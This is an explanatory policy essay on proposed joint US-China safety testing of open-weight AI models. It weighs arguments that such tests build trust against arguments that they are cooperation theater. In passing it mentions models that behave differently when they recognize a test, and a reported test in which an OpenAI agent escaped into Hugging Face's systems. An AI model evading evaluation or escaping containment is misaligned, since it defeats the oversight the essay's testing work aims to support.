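# Joint Testing of Public AI Models by the United States and China: First Step or Cooperation Theater?

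## What a joint test of a public AI model involves and who would run it

Joint testing of public AI models is a proposal for evaluators from the United States and China to examine the safety of the same open-weight model and compare their findings. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training. Chinese examples include Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models, and American ones include Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Supporters think this low-stakes exercise would build the working relationships and shared methods that stricter agreements would later need. Critics think it would let both governments look responsible without giving anything up.

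In the simplest version, an American team and a Chinese team each download the same release of a model. Before testing, they agree to ask it the same several hundred questions in English and Chinese, with the same instructions and number of attempts per question. The questions are meant to elicit falsehoods or help with fraud. Each team runs the tests on its own computers, without entering the other's laboratory. They then exchange scores, work out why the scores differ, and publish a joint account.

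Each team would run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. In The Wire China in June 2026, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper called for a looser arrangement in which a technical working group of experts from both countries would meet regularly and might eventually agree on common standards for high-risk open models. A joint test would give such a group a task to work on. Most of the engineering is routine, and the hard part is how much each side has to tell the other.

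### From choosing a model to publishing a result

To choose a model, the teams need to share only its name and version, but they also need to confirm that their files are identical. China bans Hugging Face, the largest Western site for open models, so the Chinese team would probably download the model from somewhere else. The teams can check that their copies match by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Politics limits the choice of model more than engineering does. In late October 2026, the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their IT systems, as the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). If that order covers model weights on an isolated test machine, an American government team would need an exemption to test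 one of the best-known Chinese models. Testing one model from each country would at least avoid the awkwardness of examining only one side's products.

The teams also have to choose which risk to test for, and that choice determines most of what they will have to disclose. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what each kind of safety research would expose to a rival. Tests of a model's ability to mount cyberattacks may require the partners to share sensitive information, as may tests related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Tests of how readily a model produces false or biased content need not, but the risks that are easiest to test jointly are generally those that worry security officials least.

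The teams next have to choose the tasks. Both need to use the same questions, or comparing their scores means little. But evaluators also like to keep questions secret, because a model trained on them, deliberately or by accident, gets an inflated score. For example, the company Scale AI recently built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, in partnership with the US government's testing office. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop, for its report *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the builders held the data out so that no model would have seen it. The worry is greater between rivals, since either team might pass the questions to developers at home. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that a good measure of a dangerous capability lets anyone trying to build that capability measure their progress.

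There are ways around this, at least for less sensitive subjects. The teams could write a new set of questions together, use it once and then publish it. Or each could write its own private set to a common specification and disclose only the scores, which would reveal less but weaken the comparison. Bucknall and colleagues see limited risk in jointly writing a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and mention early prototypes of secure test environments that keep the questions private.

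A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that evaluators use to draw out its best performance. Merely telling a language model to "think step by step" improved results significantly on many tasks. Two teams that elicit differently will get different scores from the same model and may mistake this for a disagreement about its safety, so they would want to agree on their methods in advance. But a technique that raises a model's test score also makes the model more useful outside the test, which is why Bucknall and colleagues count elicitation methods among the more sensitive things to share with a rival.

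A plausible compromise is to use ordinary, publicly known prompts in the common run, while each team keeps its best methods for a private run afterwards. The common score is then a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model has open weights, its full capability could be well above that score, because users can retrain it as well as prompt it. Loke and Casper cite research in which people with small computing budgets and varying expertise improved open models and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. Testing only the released version would not measure what retraining could add. To measure that, the teams would have to agree on how much retraining to attempt, and the retraining method would become another piece of sensitive information.

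Running the test requires the least exchange, since each team can keep its hardware, staff and other systems to itself. It helps if both teams use the same software, such as the British institute's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot. Both have public code, and other governments have already used them in a shared pilot. Bucknall and colleagues think such general frameworks probably reveal nothing sensitive about national infrastructure, but they warn that one partner could tamper with shared tools or plant a backdoor. Public code reduces that risk because both sides can read it.

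It is harder to decide what the teams should do with the transcripts, the full record of what the model did. Sharing them lets each side check the other's work, but also shows how the other side prompts. Scores alone might be enough for a simple question-and-answer test, but not for a test of agents, AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools to carry it out. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes an international exercise meant to examine how an agent reached its answer as well as the answer itself.

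To score the results, the two teams would need to agree on what counts as a failure, and their countries' standards differ. Some Chinese evaluators test for outputs that Beijing considers harmful to the national image, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). American evaluators would be unlikely to accept that category. The teams could leave such items out, and each could score a sample of the other's transcripts to check whether they apply the rules the same way.

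When they compare results, each side has to disclose enough of its procedure to explain any differences, but not the conclusions it draws for its own policy. The published account would need to include the model version, the method and the scores so that outsiders can repeat the test, which is possible with open weights. The two sides can withhold dangerous questions and answers. The exercise that the Australian department described aimed to improve test methods and did not rank models. American and Chinese evaluators would have stronger reasons to avoid a ranking, since a table with one country's model at the top would quickly be used as advertising. Loke and Casper themselves warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon.

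### What public weights change

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. An outside tester can send the model questions, but has to trust the company about which version is answering and what filters are applied. Deeper tests need the company's help. The American and British safety institutes had that help in 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. It is hard to imagine a Chinese government team getting the same help from OpenAI, or an American team getting it from a Chinese laboratory for an unreleased model.

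Bucknall and colleagues note that joint exercises may require partners to grant privileged access to the models being tested and to the systems that run the tests. Open weights remove the need for privileged access to the models, and if each team works on its own machines, neither needs access to the other's systems. Loke and Casper go further, saying that the partners need no blind trust and no special infrastructure. This is true of the model itself, but a team still has to trust, or find a way to check, what its partner reports about private runs.

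Public weights are easy to obtain, but they do not show how the developer trained the model or what else it has in its laboratory. According to Loke and Casper, open models have trailed the best closed ones by a few months, so a test of public weights leaves out the most capable systems in both countries. Such a test also differs from verification, which means checking that a party is keeping a commitment without relying on its word. Bucknall and colleagues illustrate the difference with training data. An evaluator might try to discover what data went into a model, while a verifier tries to confirm or refute a claim that the developer trained it on a particular dataset. In the scenario of the two teams, neither government has made a commitment that anyone could check.

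Supporters would regard the exercise more modestly, as a confidence-building measure, a limited step between rivals that aims to reduce mistrust or misunderstanding without restricting their main capabilities. Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has used the term for US-China talks on AI. He also thought the modest results of the leaders' September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support.

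### Joint tests and parallel tests

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and then pursue them independently. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 countries and the European Union affirmed their intentions on AI without undertaking any joint work. In collaboration, parties pursue a goal together, as the American and British institutes did when they tested a model jointly.

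In a joint test, two or more bodies design, run or interpret an evaluation together, which is collaboration. In a parallel test, each body runs its own evaluation and the two compare results or methods afterwards, which is coordination. The two teams in the scenario are collaborating, even though each stays at home, because they write the plan and interpret the results together. If they had only agreed on a topic and exchanged reports at the end, the test would be parallel, and neither would have shared its questions or elicitation methods.

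The United States and China already test open models, but Loke and Casper present this work as two separate national efforts with no common plan. CAISI, the American government's testing office, has tested open models including DeepSeek's for unsafe behavior and compared them with American models. In China, a leading government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

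### The possible testers

The obvious candidate to run the test on the American side is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. "AI safety institute", or AISI, is the usual term for a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models, though the British one now calls itself the AI Security Institute. In late September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", an order that TechRadar covered in *'Yes, we will make that change'*. By October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

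The office is also small. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) puts its annual budget at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for the British institute. Its place in the government is unsettled too. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. A test with China would need political approval, and such a move would bring the office closer to the people who could give it.

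The Chinese counterpart is harder to identify. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit and describes itself as China's version of an AI safety institute. "Research network", the term used in its Chinese name, is more accurate. Singer and colleagues, drawing on dozens of interviews, found that it is a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China in international discussions of AI and advises the government. Its leading figures are influential and include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. CnAISDA did not appear to have the structure to test models itself.

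CnAISDA has real but ill-defined authority to speak for the Chinese state. Singer and colleagues consider its leaders' claim to government support credible, but say that the exact relationship is unclear. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University, and they do not describe it as having power over any ministry or company. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the planning commission and the science ministry, among others, divide the oversight of AI between them, and Lee and Hedlin conclude that China still has no specialized central body comparable to CAISSI. An agreement with CnAISDA would therefore show the Americans that well-connected people in Beijing approve of the exercise, but they would still have to ask which ministry, if any, would stand behind the results.

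The testing would probably fall to CnAISDA's member bodies. Three of them have done substantial work on safety evaluations: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry; the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests resemble Western ones, such as checking whether a model will advise a user on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues add that the quality and nature of the work are sometimes hard to judge. American security officials would be wary of another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, because it has an arm that works with the military industry. It is also under the industry ministry.

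China also has evaluators outside the association. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that regulators require certain security assessments before a company launches a generative AI service to the public, and that they can inspect training data and algorithms. In July 2026 the authorities also began to build a national safety benchmark for AI models, whose concerns include data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). Whoever runs that benchmark would have reason to compare it with American methods.

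A third possible host is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI safety institutes that has already organized joint tests among its members. China is not a member, but the Network could invite Chinese evaluators as guests, or the two governments could borrow its procedures for their own exercise. The Network's exercise on agents already had broad participation, with Britain, Singapore and Japan leading it and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part.

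No public report up to 24 November 2026 describes the American and Chinese governments testing an AI model together, although researchers in the two countries write more papers together than those of any other pair, including papers on AI safety. The closest the governments have come is a stated plan to discuss methods in the official AI talks they announced in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That would involve sharing advice about testing unreleased models rather than jointly testing a public one. After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* dealt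 with human control over military decisions and with chip exports. Even the understanding on human control did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

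## The case that joint testing is a useful first step

Few advocates of cooperation between American and Chinese evaluators have explicitly called for a joint test. The clearest request came from Daniel Castro, vice-president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. In *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, Castro (2025) proposed joint red-team exercises, in which researchers deliberately try to get an advanced model to do harmful things. He wanted academic or multilateral bodies to run them, with strict protection for intellectual property, and he did not restrict them to open-weight models. Workshop participants had earlier recommended collaborative red teaming, according to the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The proceedings add that even simulation exercises can be hard to organize where trust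 is low.

The other supporters propose regular talks, a working group or shared standards. Most of their reasons also apply to a joint test, but some of these supporters would not go nearly that far.

### Why start with open models

Loke and Casper make the fullest argument for starting with open models in an article in The Wire China. It appeared a month after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to begin official talks on AI. American media had reported that the leaders would discuss unexpected behavior by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Loke and Casper described open models as a neglected subject on which the two countries had an unusually good chance of working together.

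Supporters first argue that open models are easy to check. If the two governments agreed that a released model should refuse to help with certain cyberattacks, each could test any release itself. Rivals can seldom check each other's products so easily.

Loke and Casper also think both governments want open models to thrive. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan endorsed them as a source of innovation. China has long treated open-source AI as central to its industrial strategy, and DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave officials and investors more confidence that Chinese companies could keep up despite a shortage of computing power. Open models also help China reduce the effect of American export controls on chips. Washington does not share that motive, and Loke and Casper acknowledge it as a source of tension.

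If both governments value open models, a serious incident would hurt both. Loke and Casper expect a public backlash in both countries if someone uses an open model to cause a disaster, and they expect it to hurt even developers who had nothing to do with that model. They call this a "Chernobyl Moment". Neither country could easily keep the other's models out, because people copy them across borders through channels that nobody can fully monitor. Chinese companies produced 41 percent of the models that people download from Hugging Face, even though China bans the site.

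Loke and Casper want the two countries to start cooperating soon, because rules that each writes alone will be harder to align later. No treaty would be necessary. Their working group would take advice from each country's leading developers, prepare the shared standards, and give the two sides a place to clear up misunderstandings. Much later, it might help lead to "red lines", limits on dangerous capabilities that would cover closed models too. Loke and Casper hope that cooperation that starts with open models will eventually extend to the most advanced systems. They do not mention a joint test, although one would fit easily between the first meetings and the shared standards.

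The claim that both governments want open models to thrive has held up worst. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, published in July, the technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy (2026) wrote that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. He also thought American authorities were moving toward keeping Chinese models out of government agencies and companies, and the October order against DeepSeek products was a step in that direction. Each government may like open models in general and still distrust the other's. The argument about a shared incident still holds, but if the best Chinese models stop being open, a joint test of public models will cover less of what worries Washington.

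There is better evidence that the two countries worry about similar things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents in their original languages, leaving out international declarations to see what each side tells its domestic audience. It finds at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk it tracks except privacy, with strong agreement that users should know enough about the system they are using. The study is limited as support for Loke and Casper because Loke was one of the researchers, so it is not an independent check on her view, and because the team collected the documents in April 2024, when American policy rested on an executive order by President Biden that Trump has since revoked.

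### An exchange that is not a bargain

MacCarthy and the consultant Carl Schonander (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that technical experts from the main government agencies in both countries meet often to share what they know about assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. Neither side would adopt a test or a safeguard in return for a concession. They cite as a model the 2024 statements in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce this, but each already had its own reasons for the policy.

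MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short agenda covering AI that helps with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and reliability failures, such as defective code, that could badly damage critical infrastructure. The talks would center on how to test for these risks before a model's release. They describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem on which collaboration would help, but they do not want American officials to use the talks to press China to restrict such models. The agenda would also exclude chip exports and Chinese access to restricted American models.

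MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal is less ambitious than Loke and Casper's. They say the parties should not aim for a treaty or even shared norms, and they would consider red lines only after some minimum of trust gradually returns. A joint test would suit their proposal as a way to compare methods, but not as a first draft of common rules. Although MacCarthy insists on low expectations for the talks, he was more ambitious in a piece he wrote alone on the same day, describing the exchange of information as a first step toward a system in which authorized auditors would test all models, including open Chinese ones, against common standards.

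In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Christina Knight and Scott Singer go into more detail about what the experts could safely tell each other. They start from the danger that someone anywhere could use a model from either country to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. They argue that the two countries should share how to look for risks but keep the specifics of what they find to themselves.

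For example, a "wet-lab proxy study" can measure whether an AI model helps people make dangerous substances. Researchers of varying skill attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model's help and some with only the published literature. Under Knight and Singer's rule, Americans and Chinese could discuss how to secure the laboratory and which harmless task to use, but not the prompts that got the model to help or how much biological knowledge it takes to cross a dangerous threshold. On safeguards, they could compare tools that work outside a model, such as content filters, but not techniques that require access to the model's inner workings.

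A joint test would break this rule in one respect, because the two teams would have to exchange results. That matters less with an open model, since the other side could run the same test itself, than with private prompts and weapons-related subjects. Knight and Singer favor coordinated testing for vulnerabilities and cite the joint tests by Britain and the United States as something to build on, but they do not call for an American and a Chinese team to test one model together.

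Supporters also cite a precedent from biology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed unauthorized editing of this kind and set up a national ethics committee, so many of its rules now resemble those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. This is decent evidence that Beijing will adopt outside standards when a scandal makes refusing embarrassing. It is much weaker evidence for the technical exchange that supporters want before any scandal, because the reforms followed an incident and foreign pressure rather than joint work.

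### What Chinese scholars ask for

Several Chinese academics have made proposals close to the American ones. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has written the most on the subject. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao called sweeping agreements unrealistic and asked for technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology, and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". Participants in a scenario exercise work through an imagined crisis and don't need to test a model, so this is not a proposal for joint testing, although the word "joint" makes it easy to misread as one.

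Xiao chose this exercise because her greatest fear is that a faulty AI system might do something that looks like an attack, leaving governments that distrust each other little time to find out whether it was one. In a second article that month, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) asked the two countries to support joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing. By September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) was more specific. She proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and saw room for the two sides to converge on evaluation methods and on what developers should test before release. Her proposal is much like Loke and Casper's working group, but it focuses on the most advanced systems, open or closed.

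The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. She favors exchanging methods for evaluating and red-teaming models, provided that the exchange is reciprocal. China would not accept a place in a framework that the United States had defined alone. She also objects to treating open-source models as a security problem in themselves, and wants developing countries to have a say. A joint test that ran American questions on a Chinese model would not meet her condition of reciprocity, but one that used jointly written questions on a model from each country might.

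None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government, though views like theirs help shape the debate in Beijing. Xiao complained in September that China had not yet published a clear agenda for the talks, which left Americans to propose most of the topics, so it is hard to know how much of this Chinese officials would accept.

### How a small exercise might lead to a larger one

Supporters tend to say that a modest start will "build trust" or "lay the groundwork". These phrases combine several claims about cause and effect, and a joint test might have some of the claimed effects without the others.

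The simplest argument is that people who have worked together before will find it easier to do so again. Xiao writes about building familiarity between experts, and complains that American and Chinese researchers now have few chances to meet. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues that earlier engagement helped the United States cooperate with the Soviet Union on nuclear safety, and that the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. A joint test would probably create more contact than a yearly meeting, because the teams would have to settle dozens of small questions together. But the benefit depends on the same people staying in their jobs. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the White House pushed out a new head of CAISI, the American testing office, four days after he started in April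 2026.

Agreed procedures would be less fragile than personal relationships. Once two teams have a written plan for choosing a model file, running the questions and scoring the answers, their successors can use it on another model. Castro argues that the science of how models behave under stress is the same in both countries, so researchers who share a baseline can avoid duplicating work. It is less clear how far procedures for an easy subject would transfer to a hard one. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, speaking at a Brookings event in October, suggested exchanges on models that act differently when they recognize a test. A set of questions about fraud would give the teams little practice with that problem.

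Supporters also hope joint testing will lead to shared terms. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua published a glossary in 2024, updated in January 2026, that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, according to researcher Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Li adds that there is no mechanism for getting the definitions into the work of the American standards agency. A joint test would go further than a glossary because the participants would need to agree on whether particular answers counted as failures.

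A known counterpart would matter most in a crisis. If an AI agent from one country began damaging computers in the other, officials would want to know whom to call and whether that person would understand the problem. Xiao points to a test in the summer of 2026 during which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems, and a Chinese open model helped contain it. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants the two governments to name responsible departments and agree which incidents require notification, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Xiao would begin with emergency contact points between agencies.

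This argument supports a hotline better than it supports a joint test. The people who can evaluate a model often lack the authority to make urgent decisions. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap and finds it in both governments. A joint test would at least require each government to identify its technical experts, and Asia Society hopes the official talks will push China to concentrate model testing in fewer, stronger institutions.

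The most ambitious claim is that a small success makes a larger request easier. Its best-known version comes from the American psychologist Charles Osgood, who sought a way out of the Cold War arms race. *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) proposed his strategy, which became known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side publicly announces that it intends to reduce tension. Then, on the date it promised, it takes a small conciliatory step that the other side can check. It invites a step in return but does not make its own conditional on getting one. If the rival responds, the next step can be somewhat larger and riskier. If the rival tries to exploit the opening, the first side resists, and it keeps its ability to retaliate throughout.

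Osgood argued that rivals explain away each other's friendly acts. A single gesture looks like propaganda or a trick, but a series carried out on schedule for a declared purpose is harder to dismiss. He also wanted the steps to use opportunities for cooperative projects where the rivals' interests overlapped, and a joint test of a public model would be such a project.

Joint testing fits Osgood's strategy only loosely, though, because his strategy begins with one side acting alone and a joint test needs both sides to agree first. To follow him more closely, the American testers might publish their questions and full method for one open model and invite Chinese testers to repeat the test. If a Chinese institute did so and published its results, a joint test would be a natural second step. At the October event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested something similar, starting with "selective sharing"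 of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and adding to it over time.

Osgood also thought that a step had to carry some risk for the side taking it, or the rival would have little reason to see it as sincere. Supporters of joint testing usually promote it as low-risk. Critics who want costly signals, acts that an insincere government would be less willing to perform, can therefore easily object to it.

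### The charge of naivety

Most supporters of joint testing accept that the United States and China will remain rivals in AI, and they design their proposals with that in mind. They are familiar with the objection that one country will use the testing to learn the other's methods or slow its progress.

They reply in part that the exchange exposes little. Sheehan, who proposes that each country improve safety separately while comparing notes, thinks trust between the two governments is unrealistic and also unnecessary. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he grants that Americans could not just take a Chinese official's word that he took a risk seriously. But over several meetings it becomes fairly clear whether the other side has thought hard about the problem, which is useful for judging what it may do. A joint test would check this more strictly, since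 it is difficult to bluff through a comparison of transcripts.

Sheehan also addresses the worry about leaking useful techniques. He would want even an adversary to adopt a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. But nobody knows those percentages in advance, and RAND's researchers warn that many techniques for making AI safer have other uses, as elicitation methods do. When the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would move the conversation to general approaches, which in a joint test would mean using only public prompts.

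Supporters also keep the scope narrow, above all by excluding export controls. Even Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who wants tighter controls on technology exports to China, partly agrees. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that escalation on export controls would not rule out cooperation on AI safety. But he also wants the talks to produce some constraints on Chinese AI development, which MacCarthy and Schonander wish to avoid.

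Keeping joint testing separate from other disputes may be harder than it looks from Washington. Xiao thinks progress would be easier if governments refrained from new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. The request is mild, but an American official planning new chip controls might well see it as a demand for a concession.

Finally, either side can stop. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he doubts that anyone does safety work well as a reluctant concession. A joint test is particularly easy to leave because the teams could agree to a single round on one model. A government that disliked the experience would have lost some staff time and revealed part of its method. It could not take back what it had revealed. Being able to stop therefore protects it better if its partner loses interest than if the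 partner joined to learn something specific and has already learned it. That is a reason to choose a dull subject and well-known methods for the first round.

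## The case that joint testing is cooperation theater

Supporters recommend joint testing partly because it is easy to accept and easy to leave. A critic can reply that this also makes it easy for a government that never intends to limit its own AI companies to join, take part competently and announce that it is cooperating on safety. "Cooperation theater" means activity like this, which shows an audience that two governments are cooperating without changing what either does.

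The most prominent skeptics have argued about official talks between the two governments, not about testing a model together, so their arguments need some adapting. McGuire makes the fullest case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with a dangerous model, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get American technology. He grants that talks could help build relationships and prepare for later negotiations, which is much of what supporters hope a joint test would do. But he does not expect relationships to change what the Chinese government wants.

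McGuire relies a good deal on the official AI talks of 2024. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, describes them similarly. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Chinese officials were courteous but "chose not to take the AI risk seriously". He thinks things have improved since then, with more Chinese researchers concerned about the risks and Chinese leaders speaking about them more openly. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2026), where Sheehan works, called skepticism about such talks appropriate, because the Americans had brought technical experts while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A joint test would avoid that mismatch, since diplomats could not run it, but it would not answer McGuire's main doubt, which is about what governments want. In The Wire China's *The AI Issue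 America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026), Loke and Casper were optimistic only if both sides act in good faith.

The skeptics' arguments imply four charges against a joint test. Joining it requires so little of a government that it reveals nothing about the government's intent. The test makes a government, or its country's products, look more trustworthy than they are. It replaces harder demands. It can continue for years in place of commitments.

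### What joining a cheap test reveals

Governments claim good intentions whether or not they have them, so rivals discount the claims. Political scientists think a costly signal is more persuasive because an insincere government would hesitate to send it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which is mostly about threats, James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by immediately spending resources they cannot recover, as when they mobilize troops. They can also tie their hands by making a commitment so publicly that they would suffer at home for breaking it.

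Andrew Kydd used a similar idea to explain reassurance, most fully in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a gesture reassures if it is risky enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would hesitate to make it, but not so risky that a trustworthy state would refuse too. Mikhail Gorbachev's cuts to Soviet conventional forces fit, since a government that still hoped to dominate Europe would have been reluctant to give up those troops. Expense alone is not enough, because a government that wanted only prestige might still think a lavish joint laboratory between Washington and Beijing worth the money.

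Joining an undemanding joint test is weak evidence of sincerity, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an American observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Chinese government is sincere, meaning that it would accept real limits on its AI companies if the United States did the same. Suppose also that 90 percent of sincere governments and 80 percent of insincere ones would join such a test. Out of 100 such governments, 27 of the 30 sincere ones and 56 of the 70 insincere ones would join. About 33 percent of the 83 that join would be sincere, so seeing China join would raise the observer's estimate only from 30 percent to about 33.

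Now suppose the step requires a sacrifice, so that 90 percent of sincere governments would still accept it but only 20 percent of insincere ones would. Then 27 sincere governments and 14 insincere ones accept, and the observer's belief that an accepting government is sincere rises to 27 out of 41, or about 66 percent. A Chinese observer could make the same calculation about Washington.

An observer would learn more from a government refusing the undemanding test than from one joining it. Only 3 sincere governments and 14 insincere ones refuse, so a refusal would lower the observer's belief that a government is sincere to about 18 percent. The information a refusal would provide is a small argument for proposing a test, but it would be a strange reason to run one.

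Repeating the test would help less than Osgood's strategy of announced steps might suggest. With these numbers, about 13 tests that demand little of a government would persuade the observer as much as one step that requires a real sacrifice, but only if the government decided independently each time whether to join. A government that joined the first round for show would probably join the second for the same reason.

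The calculation depends heavily on the guess that 80 percent of insincere governments would join. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported that Chinese technology companies refused to meet a visiting delegation of congressional advisers. If Chinese organizations turn down even a meeting, joining a test may be less automatic than critics assume. If only half of insincere governments would join, seeing China join would raise the observer's belief in its sincerity to about 44 percent. But the refusals are thin evidence, because they came from companies, at a time when Washington was accusing one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of misusing Anthropic's models.

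The two governments could also make the test more demanding. Each could promise in advance to publish the results for its own country's leading open model, however embarrassing, and say what it would do if the model failed. This would tie its hands in Fearon's sense, but it would also deter some sincere governments. If only half of the sincere governments accepted, along with 20 percent of the insincere ones, acceptance would raise the observer's belief in a government's sincerity to about 52 percent. Supporters recommend a low-stakes test because governments might agree to it, and this test would no longer be low-stakes.

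American critics who think friendly contact reveals little can point to recent experience. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress, reviewed the year of Trump-Xi summits in its 2026 annual report. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* quotes the commission's finding that Beijing kept up cyber operations against American infrastructure even as it managed its diplomatic relationship with Washington. The commission was judging summits, but a government that can continue cyber operations during summits could certainly continue them while comparing test scores.

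Both governments could find an undemanding test convenient. Center suspects that Beijing may see the American debate about AI risk as an opportunity for Chinese companies to keep pushing their models around the world while the United States struggles with the problem. A joint test would let China do this and still look concerned. Trump called the growing fears about AI a "hoax" in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). He also said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A test with China would give his administration something to point to when people asked what it was doing about safety.

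### Whom the test would make respectable

Some Americans object to giving Chinese AI experts a platform at all. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a Capitol Hill panel that included Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a governance committee backed by China's science ministry. Representative Pat Harrigan complained that Sanders wanted to hand China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said Americans should not partner with the Chinese Communist Party in such discussions. Both remarks appeared in Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*.

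Neither Harrigan nor Sobolik was talking about evaluations. Harrigan's complaint applies only if the test leads to shared standards, as Loke and Casper hope, because two teams comparing scores are not making American policy. Sobolik's applies more directly, because CnAISDA, whose relationship to the Chinese state is still unclear, would gain standing if an American government office treated it as an equal.

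The effect on products is a more serious worry. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported on American companies' use of Chinese models. They compared these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The committees found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and they regard this as a deliberate strategy by Beijing to make other countries dependent. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also connects China's open models to its industrial dominance.

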